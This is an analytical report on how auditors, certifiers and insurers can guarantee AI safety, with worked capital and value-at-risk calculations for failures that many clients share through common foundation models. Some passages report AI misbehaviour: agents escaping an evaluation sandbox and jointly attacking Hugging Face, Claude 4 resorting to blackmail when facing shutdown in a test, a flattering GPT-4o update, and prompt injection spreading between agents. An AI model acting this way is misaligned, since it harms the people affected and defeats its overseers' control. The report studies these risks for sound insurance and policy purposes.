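# How Much Third Parties Can Guarantee About AI Safety: Capital, Premiums and Exposure Limits When Failures Are Correlated

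## What a third party promises about an AI system, and what backs the promise

In third-party assurance of artificial intelligence (AI), an independent organisation assesses an AI system, or the company behind it, against a stated safety standard. Auditors, testing laboratories, certification bodies and insurers all do this work. Some of them also promise to pay if a system fails after they have assessed it or agreed to cover it. Any third party that makes such a promise is a guarantor.

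Demand for these promises comes from businesses and legislators. Businesses want to buy AI products from young vendors with no track record. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes warranties, safety certificates and proofs of insurance as ways for such vendors to signal quality to wary customers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market.) Many legislators doubt that agencies can write and update technical rules fast enough, and some have turned to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems or developers against set standards.

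In both settings, the promise is worth no more than the guarantor can pay when claims arrive. This limit is easy to forget when claims arrive one at a time. It matters more than usual with AI because many companies build their products on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses). One defect in that model can produce claims from many clients in the same week. Failures that tend to occur together are called correlated, and they cause most of the difficulty in guaranteeing AI safety.

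### Four kinds of promise

Vendors use words like "assured" and "verified" loosely, to mean any of four promises. The promises differ in what the guarantor owes if the assessment proves wrong.

An auditor examines evidence and gives an *opinion*, for example that a developer follows its own published safety policy. The auditor owes competent work and is liable for a wrong opinion only if it was negligent. A claimant must generally prove that a reasonably careful auditor would have found the problem and that missing it caused the loss.

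A *certificate* is a declaration that a system met a published standard when the certifier examined it, often with a mark that the vendor may display. If the declaration proves wrong, the certifier suspends or withdraws it. Beyond that, the certifier's liability resembles an auditor's, because a certificate on its own includes no promise to pay for failures. Certificates for AI also become outdated quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour keep changing.

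With a *performance warranty*, the guarantor promises a remedy if the system misses a stated target, such as an error rate of no more than 3% over three months. The buyer has to show only that the system missed the target, not that anyone was careless in checking it beforehand. With a *bond*, a third party called a surety promises to pay the buyer if the vendor does not perform. The surety can then recover the money from the vendor, so it bears the final loss only when the vendor cannot repay. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI model performance since 2018, according to the law professor Weil in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

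An *insurance policy* is a promise to pay for losses of a described kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) separates the policyholder's own operational losses, such as data damaged by an AI agent, from its legal liability to a customer or member of the public who sues. A claim depends on the policy's wording, not on whether the insurer was negligent. The insurer may refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the contract's terms, for instance by acting recklessly.

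The money behind the four promises takes different routes:

| Promise | Who usually pays the fee | Who may claim | Which funds pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The audited company | The client; outsiders only where the law lets them sue for negligence | The auditor's assets and any professional liability insurance |
| Certificate | The vendor | The client; in some legal systems, people who relied on the certificate | The certifier's assets and any liability insurance |
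| Warranty or bond | The vendor, who may pass the cost on in the price | The buyer or another named beneficiary | The warrantor's or surety's funds, or an insurer's behind them |
| Insurance policy | The policyholder | The policyholder; an injured outsider normally claims against the policyholder first | The insurer's premiums and capital |

In the first two rows, the company being assessed normally pays the assessor, while the people who rely on the result may have no contract with the assessor. Auditors' contracts often cap what even the client can recover. Someone injured by a certified system may therefore be able to use the certificate only as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer. The rows can also overlap. If an auditor has professional liability insurance, an insurer's money backs its opinion, but only for negligence and only up to the policy limit.

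### Premium, limit, capital and insolvency

Insurance terms fit all four promises, because in each the guarantor accepts a possible loss in exchange for a fee. The fee for a policy is the *premium*. The *limit* is the most the guarantor must pay under one contract. Its *exposure* is the amount clients could require it to pay, under one contract or all of them together. *Capital* is the guarantor's own money for paying losses beyond those it expects. A guarantor becomes *insolvent* when it owes more than it has.

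A hypothetical guarantor certifies 200 AI deployments and promises to pay up to $1 million on each. Every deployment has a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs the full $1 million, and the guarantor has $20 million of capital. These numbers are illustrative assumptions.

In an average year four deployments fail, at a cost of $4 million. To break even on claims, before paying for staff or testing, the guarantor must charge each of its 200 clients $20,000. If it charges exactly that, it has $4 million in premiums and $20 million in capital, or $24 million in total, to pay the year's claims. Four failures leave its capital untouched, ten reduce it to $14 million, and twenty-four use it all up. A twenty-fifth makes the guarantor insolvent. Its total exposure is $200 million, more than eight times the $24 million it holds.

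If the deployments fail for unrelated reasons, 25 failures in one year are so unlikely that the guarantor can ignore the possibility. But if a defect in a shared foundation model hits 60 clients, the guarantor owes $60 million, and if the claimants divide its $24 million equally, each receives 40 cents on the dollar. If the defect hits all 200, each receives 12 cents. The contract has the same $1 million limit in every case, so a client cannot tell from it how much it would recover.

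### Promises larger than the guarantor's means

A company that cannot pay the damages it owes is *judgment-proof*. Trout applies the term to AI developers, which could become insolvent after a large enough catastrophe or a collapse in investor confidence, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the unpaid damages. A guarantor can be judgment-proof too, which leaves a shortfall in compensation and, less obviously, affects the guarantor's own diligence.

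Suppose the guarantor in the example believes there is a 1% chance each year of one defect hitting all 200 clients, and that a deeper test of the foundation model, costing $400,000 a year, would halve that chance. The test would prevent an average of $1 million of client losses a year (0.5% of $200 million), well above its cost. But the guarantor can lose no more than the $24 million it has, so the test is worth at most $120,000 a year to it (0.5% of $24 million), and it will not run the test if it counts only its own money.

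Larger promises do not fix this. If the guarantor promised $2 million in each contract, it would owe up to $400 million, but the only new money behind the promise would be any extra premium it collected. More capital would help because claimants would recover more and the guarantor would have more to lose by skipping the test.

Guarantors also risk losing their reputation, their licence and the fees they hope to earn later. A firm that values these enough might well pay for the test. But losing them doesn't compensate victims, and the risk is a weak incentive for a firm that is already near insolvency.

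### Auditors and the case for limited safe harbours

Brundage and colleagues, a large group from auditing, policy and AI safety organisations, want independent auditors to examine the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models using non-public information. They observe that auditors typically hold far less capital than either developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and to their actual part in causing a harm. Such an auditor could rationally refuse the highest-risk engagements, where an independent assessment is most valuable.

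The client, as well as injured outsiders, may sue the third party, for example when an honest but critical finding causes a backlash against the client's products or a fall in its share price. A developer can also act against independent researchers without going to court, by suspending their accounts for testing that breaches its terms of service.

Brundage and colleagues propose a limited *safe harbour*, a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. It would cover good-faith testing under disclosed rules of engagement. Testers would have to disclose findings responsibly, refrain from misusing sensitive information, and demonstrate compliance if a dispute arose. The rule would protect them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and developers could offer much of this protection by contract before any legislature acts. The group rejects blanket immunity.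 It warns in particular of a liability gap, in which an audit covers some harm but the law holds neither the developer nor the auditor responsible for it.

Auditor immunity looks like a reasonable trade for very large losses. Victims give up a claim that the auditor could have paid only a small fraction of, and in return auditors accept work they would otherwise refuse. But for a loss of a few million dollars, victims give up a claim that the auditor or its insurer might have paid in full. The argument also assumes that the developer is liable and able to pay. If the auditor is immune and the developer is insolvent, victims may go uncompensated even where the law leaves no gap in liability.

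### Whether insurers should do the verifying

If auditors have too little at stake, the job could go to someone with more. In the July 2026 essay, Weil argues that liability insurers should verify the safety of frontier developers, replacing IVOs that the developers select and pay. Weil starts with the conflict of interest that discredited credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities shopped for the best rating, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. An IVO that depends on developers for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient, and competition between IVOs makes this worse.

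Supporters of the IVO model often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil uses the same example against them. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Trout and colleagues also credit insurers with founding UL to manage the new hazards of electricity. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, and in Weil's account the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are largely the people it might burn, so they demand a credible mark. Frontier AI lacks this check because a model that attacks another company's computers may harm neither its developer nor its user.

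Weil's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover that a developer must carry and check the insurer's solvency, neither of which requires judging which models are safe. The insurer would assess the developer itself or hire specialists to do so. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. Its money would stay at risk throughout the policy, so it would have reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand fixes. The developer would keep its full legal liability.

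Advocates of IVOs rely on licensing to keep verifiers honest. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the model in several states, wants verifiers to compete under one public standard and the government to be able to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate in practice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Fathom supports, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

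Weil replies that policing verifiers this closely requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess them, and the lack of such a body was the reason for using private verifiers. The objection is fair about detection but understates the penalty. Revoking a verifier's license takes away all its future business, which for a small firm may be worth more than its capital. But a regulator might hesitate to impose this penalty on one of only a handful of licensed firms, and revocation comes after the harm and compensates nobody.

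Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout is responding, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that lead companies to reduce risk. Insured companies may take more risk because someone else will pay (moral hazard). Trout accepts this danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where companies already had too little reason to be careful, as in a race between AI developers. Trout also concedes that liability insurers sometimes do better by spending on lawyers than on safety. In cyber insurance, some insurers have supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

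Weil concedes the most important limitation, which is that insurers are also judgment-proof for extreme but very unlikely catastrophes, and so have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Competition would make them price only the "insurable layer" of reasonably likely harms, which private capital can pay for, and leave the extreme risks out of the premium. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of the risks left out. Disclosure is more useful than liability here, because an insurer bankrupted by a catastrophe cannot pay damages for a false assessment either.

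When failures are correlated, the insurable layer ends at smaller losses than it first appears. In the example above, each loss is only $1 million, an ordinary sum for an insurer, but the guarantor still fails if 25 of them coincide. An insurer that ignored a 1% yearly chance of such a shared failure would look well run in 99 years out of 100 on average, and could undercut a rival that charged for the risk. Weil's claim that an insurer pays for its own underpricing holds only while the insurer has capital left. Weil does say that one of the conditions for the model to work is enough capital for the losses underwritten, but much depends on how a regulator would calculate that amount.

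The two camps are also partly concerned with different losses. The federal bill focuses IVOs on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. While policy limits remain as low as they are now, most insurable losses fall below that threshold. Weil's best answer is that the same precautions, such as tighter security and stronger containment during testing, reduce both kinds of loss. This is plausible for accidents that start small and grow, but less so for a catastrophe that has no smaller version for insurers to learn from.

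### What the law requires of verifiers

Connecticut has gone further with IVOs than any other US state. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) takes effect on 1 October 2027 and creates a pilot programme that ends on 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. An applicant must describe the risks it will verify against, its definition of acceptable risk, its metrics and methods, its safeguards for independence and the qualifications of its staff. The Act does not require applicants to hold capital or insurance, but the commissioner may demand additional information, which could presumably include proof of funds.

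Verification is voluntary, and Fathom says developers who obtain it get a trusted seal of approval and evidentiary support in litigation. A developer may present its verification only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for a harm within the approved scope. It may not do so if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. The commissioner may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm that the programme claimed to prevent and the failure reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. In the terms used above, this verification is a certificate backed by the threat of withdrawn approval, and there is no fund to compensate injured people.

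The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own published safety framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. The bill sets no minimum capital and requires no insurance.

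The bill would also relieve IVOs of nearly all liability for the losses they are meant to prevent. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims arising from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations under the bill could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. A company that lost property could not sue the IVO for that loss. This immunity goes well beyond the conditional safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The bill leaves the developer's own liability in place, so it does not create a gap in legal liability, but compensation for losses above $1 billion would depend on what the developer can pay.

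Weil believes an amendment could tie the bill's verification system to insurance. The amendment would need careful drafting, because an insurer that pays for a developer's accidents arguably has a financial interest in that developer, which the audit provision forbids.

The bill is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced it on 23 July 2026 and in September hoped for a committee hearing in November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. When the session ends, Democrats take control of the House committee that holds the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

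*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, describes Illinois's SB 315, signed that month, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. The federal bill would bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers in this area. Saxena reports that the office of its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, expects the bill to bring the Illinois, California and New York frontier laws under federal control.

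Article 31 of the European Union's AI Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems, to take out appropriate liability insurance for their assessment work. The duty does not apply if the member state assumes the liability under national law or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount of cover. The insurance covers only the notified body's own liability, so a person injured by an AI system that the body had assessed carefully but wrongly would usually have no claim on that insurance.

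## Finding the failures that clients share and estimating how likely they are

The amount of insurance or capital a verifier needs depends on how many of its clients one cause can harm in the same year. To work this out, the verifier lists what its clients have in common, then estimates how often each shared element will fail and how much damage would follow. It can make the list mostly by asking clients the right questions, but the estimates are much harder because AI has so far produced few large shared failures to learn from.

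### Listing what clients have in common

A guarantor can keep a register with one row for each contract and one column for each thing that could fail. This helps it see accumulation, the build-up of exposure to the same cause across many contracts. Trout and colleagues name six sources of accumulation: changes in the law, cloud hosts, widely used applications and tools, foundation model providers, weaknesses common to the whole technology, and interactions between agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision). The table below adds safety tests to these and lists model updates separately from models.

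| Shared cause | What to record for each client | How one failure reaches many clients |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Model, version and any backup model | A defect produces the same wrong output or action wherever companies use the model |
| Model update | Whether the client fixes the version or accepts updates automatically | Behaviour changes at once for every client that accepts the update |
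| Cloud host | Provider and region | An outage or wrong setting stops every system in the region |
| Agent software | Tools, connectors and payment services the agent can use | One bug exposes data or money at every customer of the tool's maker |
| Attack technique | Whether the system reads outside text, such as emails, and what it can then do | Attackers reuse a method that works |
| Safety test | Test suite, version and any AI model that grades the answers | Every client that passed may have the same undetected flaw |
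| Legal ruling | Jurisdiction and type of use | A court makes a whole class of AI users liable |

Several of these shared failures have already happened on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, but reversed the update a week later because the model was reinforcing some users' delusions. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building business agents, that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it. Trout and colleagues describe both cases and add that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. A ruling can affect clients that have no technology in common, and courts may apply it to harm from earlier years.

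A model can also cause losses by becoming unavailable. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a framework from the risk analytics firm CyberCube, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for only three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards.

Filling in the register requires the client's cooperation. A scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, as Laux and colleagues explain, but not what the company uses Claude for or which other systems Claude can reach. A questionnaire covers more but soon goes out of date. The CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* quotes a mid-2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in which respondents said that underwriters collect little data on clients' use of AI. A certifier should have better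 data, since it has already examined the system.

The guarantor's own safety test needs a column because every client shares it, whatever model or cloud they use. Suppose all 200 clients in the running example have the same flaw, which will cost $1 million wherever it goes undetected, and the guarantor's test has a 5% chance of missing it. If the misses were independent from client to client, the test would clear about ten flawed clients, and the guarantor could pay for the losses from its $24 million. But a test often misses a flaw because nobody thought to look for it, and then it misses the flaw at every client. The average loss is still $10 million, but the guarantor now has a 95% chance of catching all 200 flaws and a 5% chance of owing $200 million.

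### How many clients depend on the same provider

Three foundation model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. If the guarantor's 200 clients mirror the market, more than 160 of them depend on the three model providers, so at least 54 depend on the same provider. At least 40 use the same cloud company. If half the clients of the largest model provider each had a failure that required a full-limit payout, the guarantor would go bankrupt.

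Spreading policies across regions protects an insurer less against AI failures than against hurricanes. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once.

One defect doesn't necessarily affect all of a provider's customers. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, because the developer notices and switches, but not while a model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody has spotted. Switching also helps little if the second model makes the same mistakes.

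### Whether different models make different mistakes

Researchers have looked for shared failures mainly by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

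Brand names can badly mislead a guarantor about how different two models are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A guarantor who listed them as two models would in effect have counted one model twice.

Certifiers that use one AI model to grade another have a related problem. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. A guarantor that grades every client's system with the same model can miss the same mistakes in all of them.

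Random choice is a crude baseline, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They ran 38 models five times on each of ten benchmarks and compared all 703 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the agreement expected by chance from how often the two models erred and how often the other 36 chose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, pairs averaged about 0.14, a weaker link than the raw percentages suggest. But the correction also discounts wrong answers that nearly every model chooses, which are the most dangerous ones for a guarantor whose clients use many different models.

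To predict which models fail together, Tieman and Markou took the models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much more a program could compress two models' answers together than separately. A large saving means that the answers share patterns. After adjusting for the characters each model used, they found that the pairs with the least in common scored 0.086 for correlated failure, while the pairs with the most scored 0.167. When they sorted pairs by the meaning of their answers instead, the scores barely differed (0.141 against 0.139). A guarantor could run the compression test without access to the models' internals, but shared patterns predict correlated failure too loosely to certify any particular pair as independent.

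Clients that use the same model are much closer to a single risk. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper on simulated betting markets, reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model. At that level, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies could not raise that number above about 1.5. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

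*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even independent forecasters would have correlated errors. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

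Computer programs are a better test, because a program either handles an input correctly or fails. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, and that programs written by the same model did so most often. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so a guarantor gains little diversity from clients who give the same model different instructions. Failures also coincided most on unusual inputs, which routine testing is least likely to include.

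None of these experiments measured losses. They gave every model the same task, whereas clients as different as a hospital and a law firm rarely do so at the same time. Shared weaknesses are most dangerous when an outsider gives every client's model the same input, such as an attacker who sends one malicious email to thousands of agents. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on nearly all models, as well as hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues note that these remain proofs of concept and have caused no major loss.

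### Outages, and many copies of one agent

Failures of ordinary software give some idea of how large the losses could be. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in 2024, and Trout and colleagues put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. Neither figure separates out what insurers paid, which is normally much less than the total because many businesses have no cover for outages and policies that include it usually start paying only after a waiting period. A guarantor has to apply its own contract terms to such figures before it can use them.

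Outages are also a relatively mild form of shared failure, because everyone notices them and most of the damage stops when service returns. Laux and colleagues distinguish this loss of availability from a loss of integrity, in which a system keeps running but does the wrong thing. A guarantor of AI safety mainly promises integrity, and the losses from an integrity failure can grow until somebody notices it.

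In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, whereas Laux and colleagues describe the incident as one agent cheating on a test problem. Treating these agents as separate risks, each with a small chance of misbehaving, would have badly underestimated the chance of hundreds misbehaving together.

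The agents influenced one another, so the incident does not show how copies at unrelated companies would behave without contact. Trout and colleagues expect contact between companies' agents to grow enormously, and they compare the possible feedback loops to bank runs and flash crashes caused by trading algorithms. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

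### Why incident counts are not loss rates

There have been few large shared failures, so a guarantor might try to extrapolate from the many small incidents on record. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in the 2026 study *Understanding AI risk*, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against treating these rates as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what each database covers.

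A loss rate is the number of failures divided by the number of systems that could have failed, and incident databases give neither number reliably. The monitor behind the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) collects news reports, so it will miss an error that a bank settles quietly. The databases also do not count the systems that ran without trouble. Trout and colleagues roughly correct for this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but the calculation shows that incidents can rise steeply while each use becomes safer.

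The databases also lack reliable figures for losses. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) cites an estimate by the data company Verisk that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some insurance impact, which could mean a claim of any size. CSIS notes that false statements by AI systems cost Air Canada C$812 in one case and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google in another.

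A guarantor worried about shared failures needs to know which incidents had a common cause, as well as accurate loss amounts. A database might record a hundred complaints about one faulty update as a hundred entries or as one. Recent figures may also understate future losses. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes AI losses as comparatively low so far, but warns that losses have historically lagged adoption.

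### Building an estimate from scenarios and safety tests

Insurers have covered new technologies before without much claims data. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) notes that cyber insurers relied on measures of exposure, scenarios and catastrophe models before they had long claims histories. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers rated accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and credit much of this accuracy to the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections.

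A scenario traces one specific event through the register. Suppose an update makes a provider's model obey instructions hidden in incoming documents. The register shows that 90 of the guarantor's 200 clients use the model, that 60 of them accept updates automatically, and that 45 of those 60 let the agent move money or change records. If these 45 clients each lose $600,000 before the provider repairs the fault, the guarantor owes $27 million, $3 million more than it has. (These figures are illustrative.) The agent's powers matter because, as Zhu observes, the same model may pose a modest risk as a drafting aid and a much greater one inside a payment system.

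The guarantor then needs to estimate how likely this failure is. It might estimate a 20% chance each year that an update introduces the weakness, a 30% chance that safety tests miss it, and a 20% chance that attackers exploit it widely before it is fixed. Multiplying the three gives 1.2% a year. But if each estimate could be half or double the true value, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.15% to 9.6% a year.

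Safety evaluations can narrow some of this range. The guarantor can test each new version of a model to learn how often updates introduce weaknesses, and plant known faults to check how many its tests catch. Neither predicts what attackers will do. Zhu therefore treats published evaluations as evidence of how losses might arise, not as loss experience. For example, when Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in an artificial test in which it faced shutdown, insurers learned that such behaviour was possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use or what it would cost.

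Ordinary benchmarks are weaker evidence, for reasons that Gallagher Re set out in a June 2026 report. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the broker found that:

- benchmarks measure performance rather than behaviour, so a high-scoring model can still make inconsistent decisions or misread instructions;
- developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable;
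- narrow tests push models towards similar behaviour, which increases concentration risk;
- current methods do not measure whether several clients' systems could fail together;
- deployed systems face a practically infinite range of inputs, which fixed safeguards cannot cover.

Leading models also score too close to the maximum on several benchmarks for insurers to tell good risks from bad. Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test models with realistic and hostile inputs, and to repeat the tests as models change. A guarantor with many clients on one model may be able to afford this. One independent set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, and the results are relevant to every client that uses the model.

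However, testers cannot always get access to a model. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, after which Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, described models with restricted distribution as a new category of frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, but a private guarantor without access would have to rely on other people's results.

### What a clean record proves

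After several quiet years, a guarantor can estimate the rate of unrelated failures fairly well, but not the rate of shared ones. The guarantor in the running example observes 200 clients for five years, or 1,000 client-years. If it sees 20 unrelated failures, its best estimate is 2% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%.

For a shared failure, the number of clients makes no difference. If all 200 use one model, each year is a single trial of that model, and five quiet years are five trials. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a shared failure, and assume that it stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of five years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so long a quiet run would have only a 5% chance:

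(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five years without a shared failure are therefore compatible with a yearly probability of such a failure of up to about 45%, whether the guarantor has 200 clients or 20,000. If the guarantor with 200 clients wrongly counted its 1,000 client-years as independent trials, it would calculate an upper bound of 0.3%, which is 150 times too low.

The 45% is an upper bound, not a forecast. A guarantor that started by treating every probability as equally likely would now estimate a 14% chance of a shared failure next year. Its record also does little to narrow the range from the scenario, because five years without a shared failure would have a 99% chance if the yearly probability were 0.15% and a 60% chance if it were 9.6%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 299 years without a shared failure.

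Spreading clients over three models helps a little. If the models failed independently and at the same rate, five years would provide 15 trials and lower the upper bound on that rate to 18%. The studies of correlated errors suggest that the failures are not independent, so the true bound is higher. Counting all five years also overstates the evidence, because providers may replace a model several times in that period and the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

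### Whether shared model failure is insurable

Trout and colleagues believe that insurers can manage accumulation among companies that build on foundation models. Providers fix faults quickly and rebuild much of the technology every few months, so hidden defects have less time to pile up than in older forms of liability, such as toxic substance claims. Security researchers found most of the known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale. Insurers also exclude large failures of model providers and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, measures that the group calls blunt but effective.

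CSIS is more pessimistic. Its report argues that if one failure can cause losses at thousands of policyholders, the insurer's pool is effectively one large client, and that no insurer has yet priced that risk credibly. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few foundation models was the only new problem outside conventional private insurance. Its evidence is what insurers say publicly about their cover, which may differ from what they would pay on a claim.

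The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Trout and colleagues themselves list failures of upstream model providers as "currently uninsurable" and advise insurers to exclude them. Insurers can manage accumulation largely because clients keep this risk, so a client who wanted a guarantee against the model failing would not get it from a policy with that exclusion.

Frequent updates fix faults sooner, but every update can introduce a new fault and makes the guarantor's record less informative. Low limits are also not enough on their own to guarantee payment. Even with a limit of $1 million per client, the guarantor in the running example can be sure of paying everyone only if few enough of its clients use the affected model.

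## Calculating capital and the largest amount that can be guaranteed

A guarantor's capital limits how many clients of one model it can cover. The guarantor can calculate the capital its clients require, or how much it can guarantee with the capital it has. Either way, it first chooses the chance of insolvency it will accept, such as one year in 200, and then finds the corresponding *value at risk* (VaR). For one year in 200, this is the 99.5% VaR, the smallest sum that covers a year's losses with a probability of at least 99.5%.

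### Independent failures

In the running example, 200 clients each have a 2% chance per year of a $1 million loss, so the guarantor expects to pay $4 million a year. If clients fail independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, with a 99.25% chance of nine or fewer and a 99.75% chance of ten or fewer. The 99.5% VaR is therefore $10 million. Break-even premiums cover the first $4 million, so the guarantor needs $6 million of capital. It has $20 million, so it would go bankrupt only if 25 or more clients failed, and the chance of that is about one in two trillion.

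Pooling works because risk grows more slowly than the business. Measure losses in millions of dollars, so that one client's loss is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is *p*, and its variance (the average squared distance from the expected value) is *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent losses add up, so *N* clients have an expected loss of *Np* and a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Divided by the expected loss, it gives the relative risk:

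√(*Np*(1 − *p*)) / *Np* = √((1 − *p*) / *Np*)

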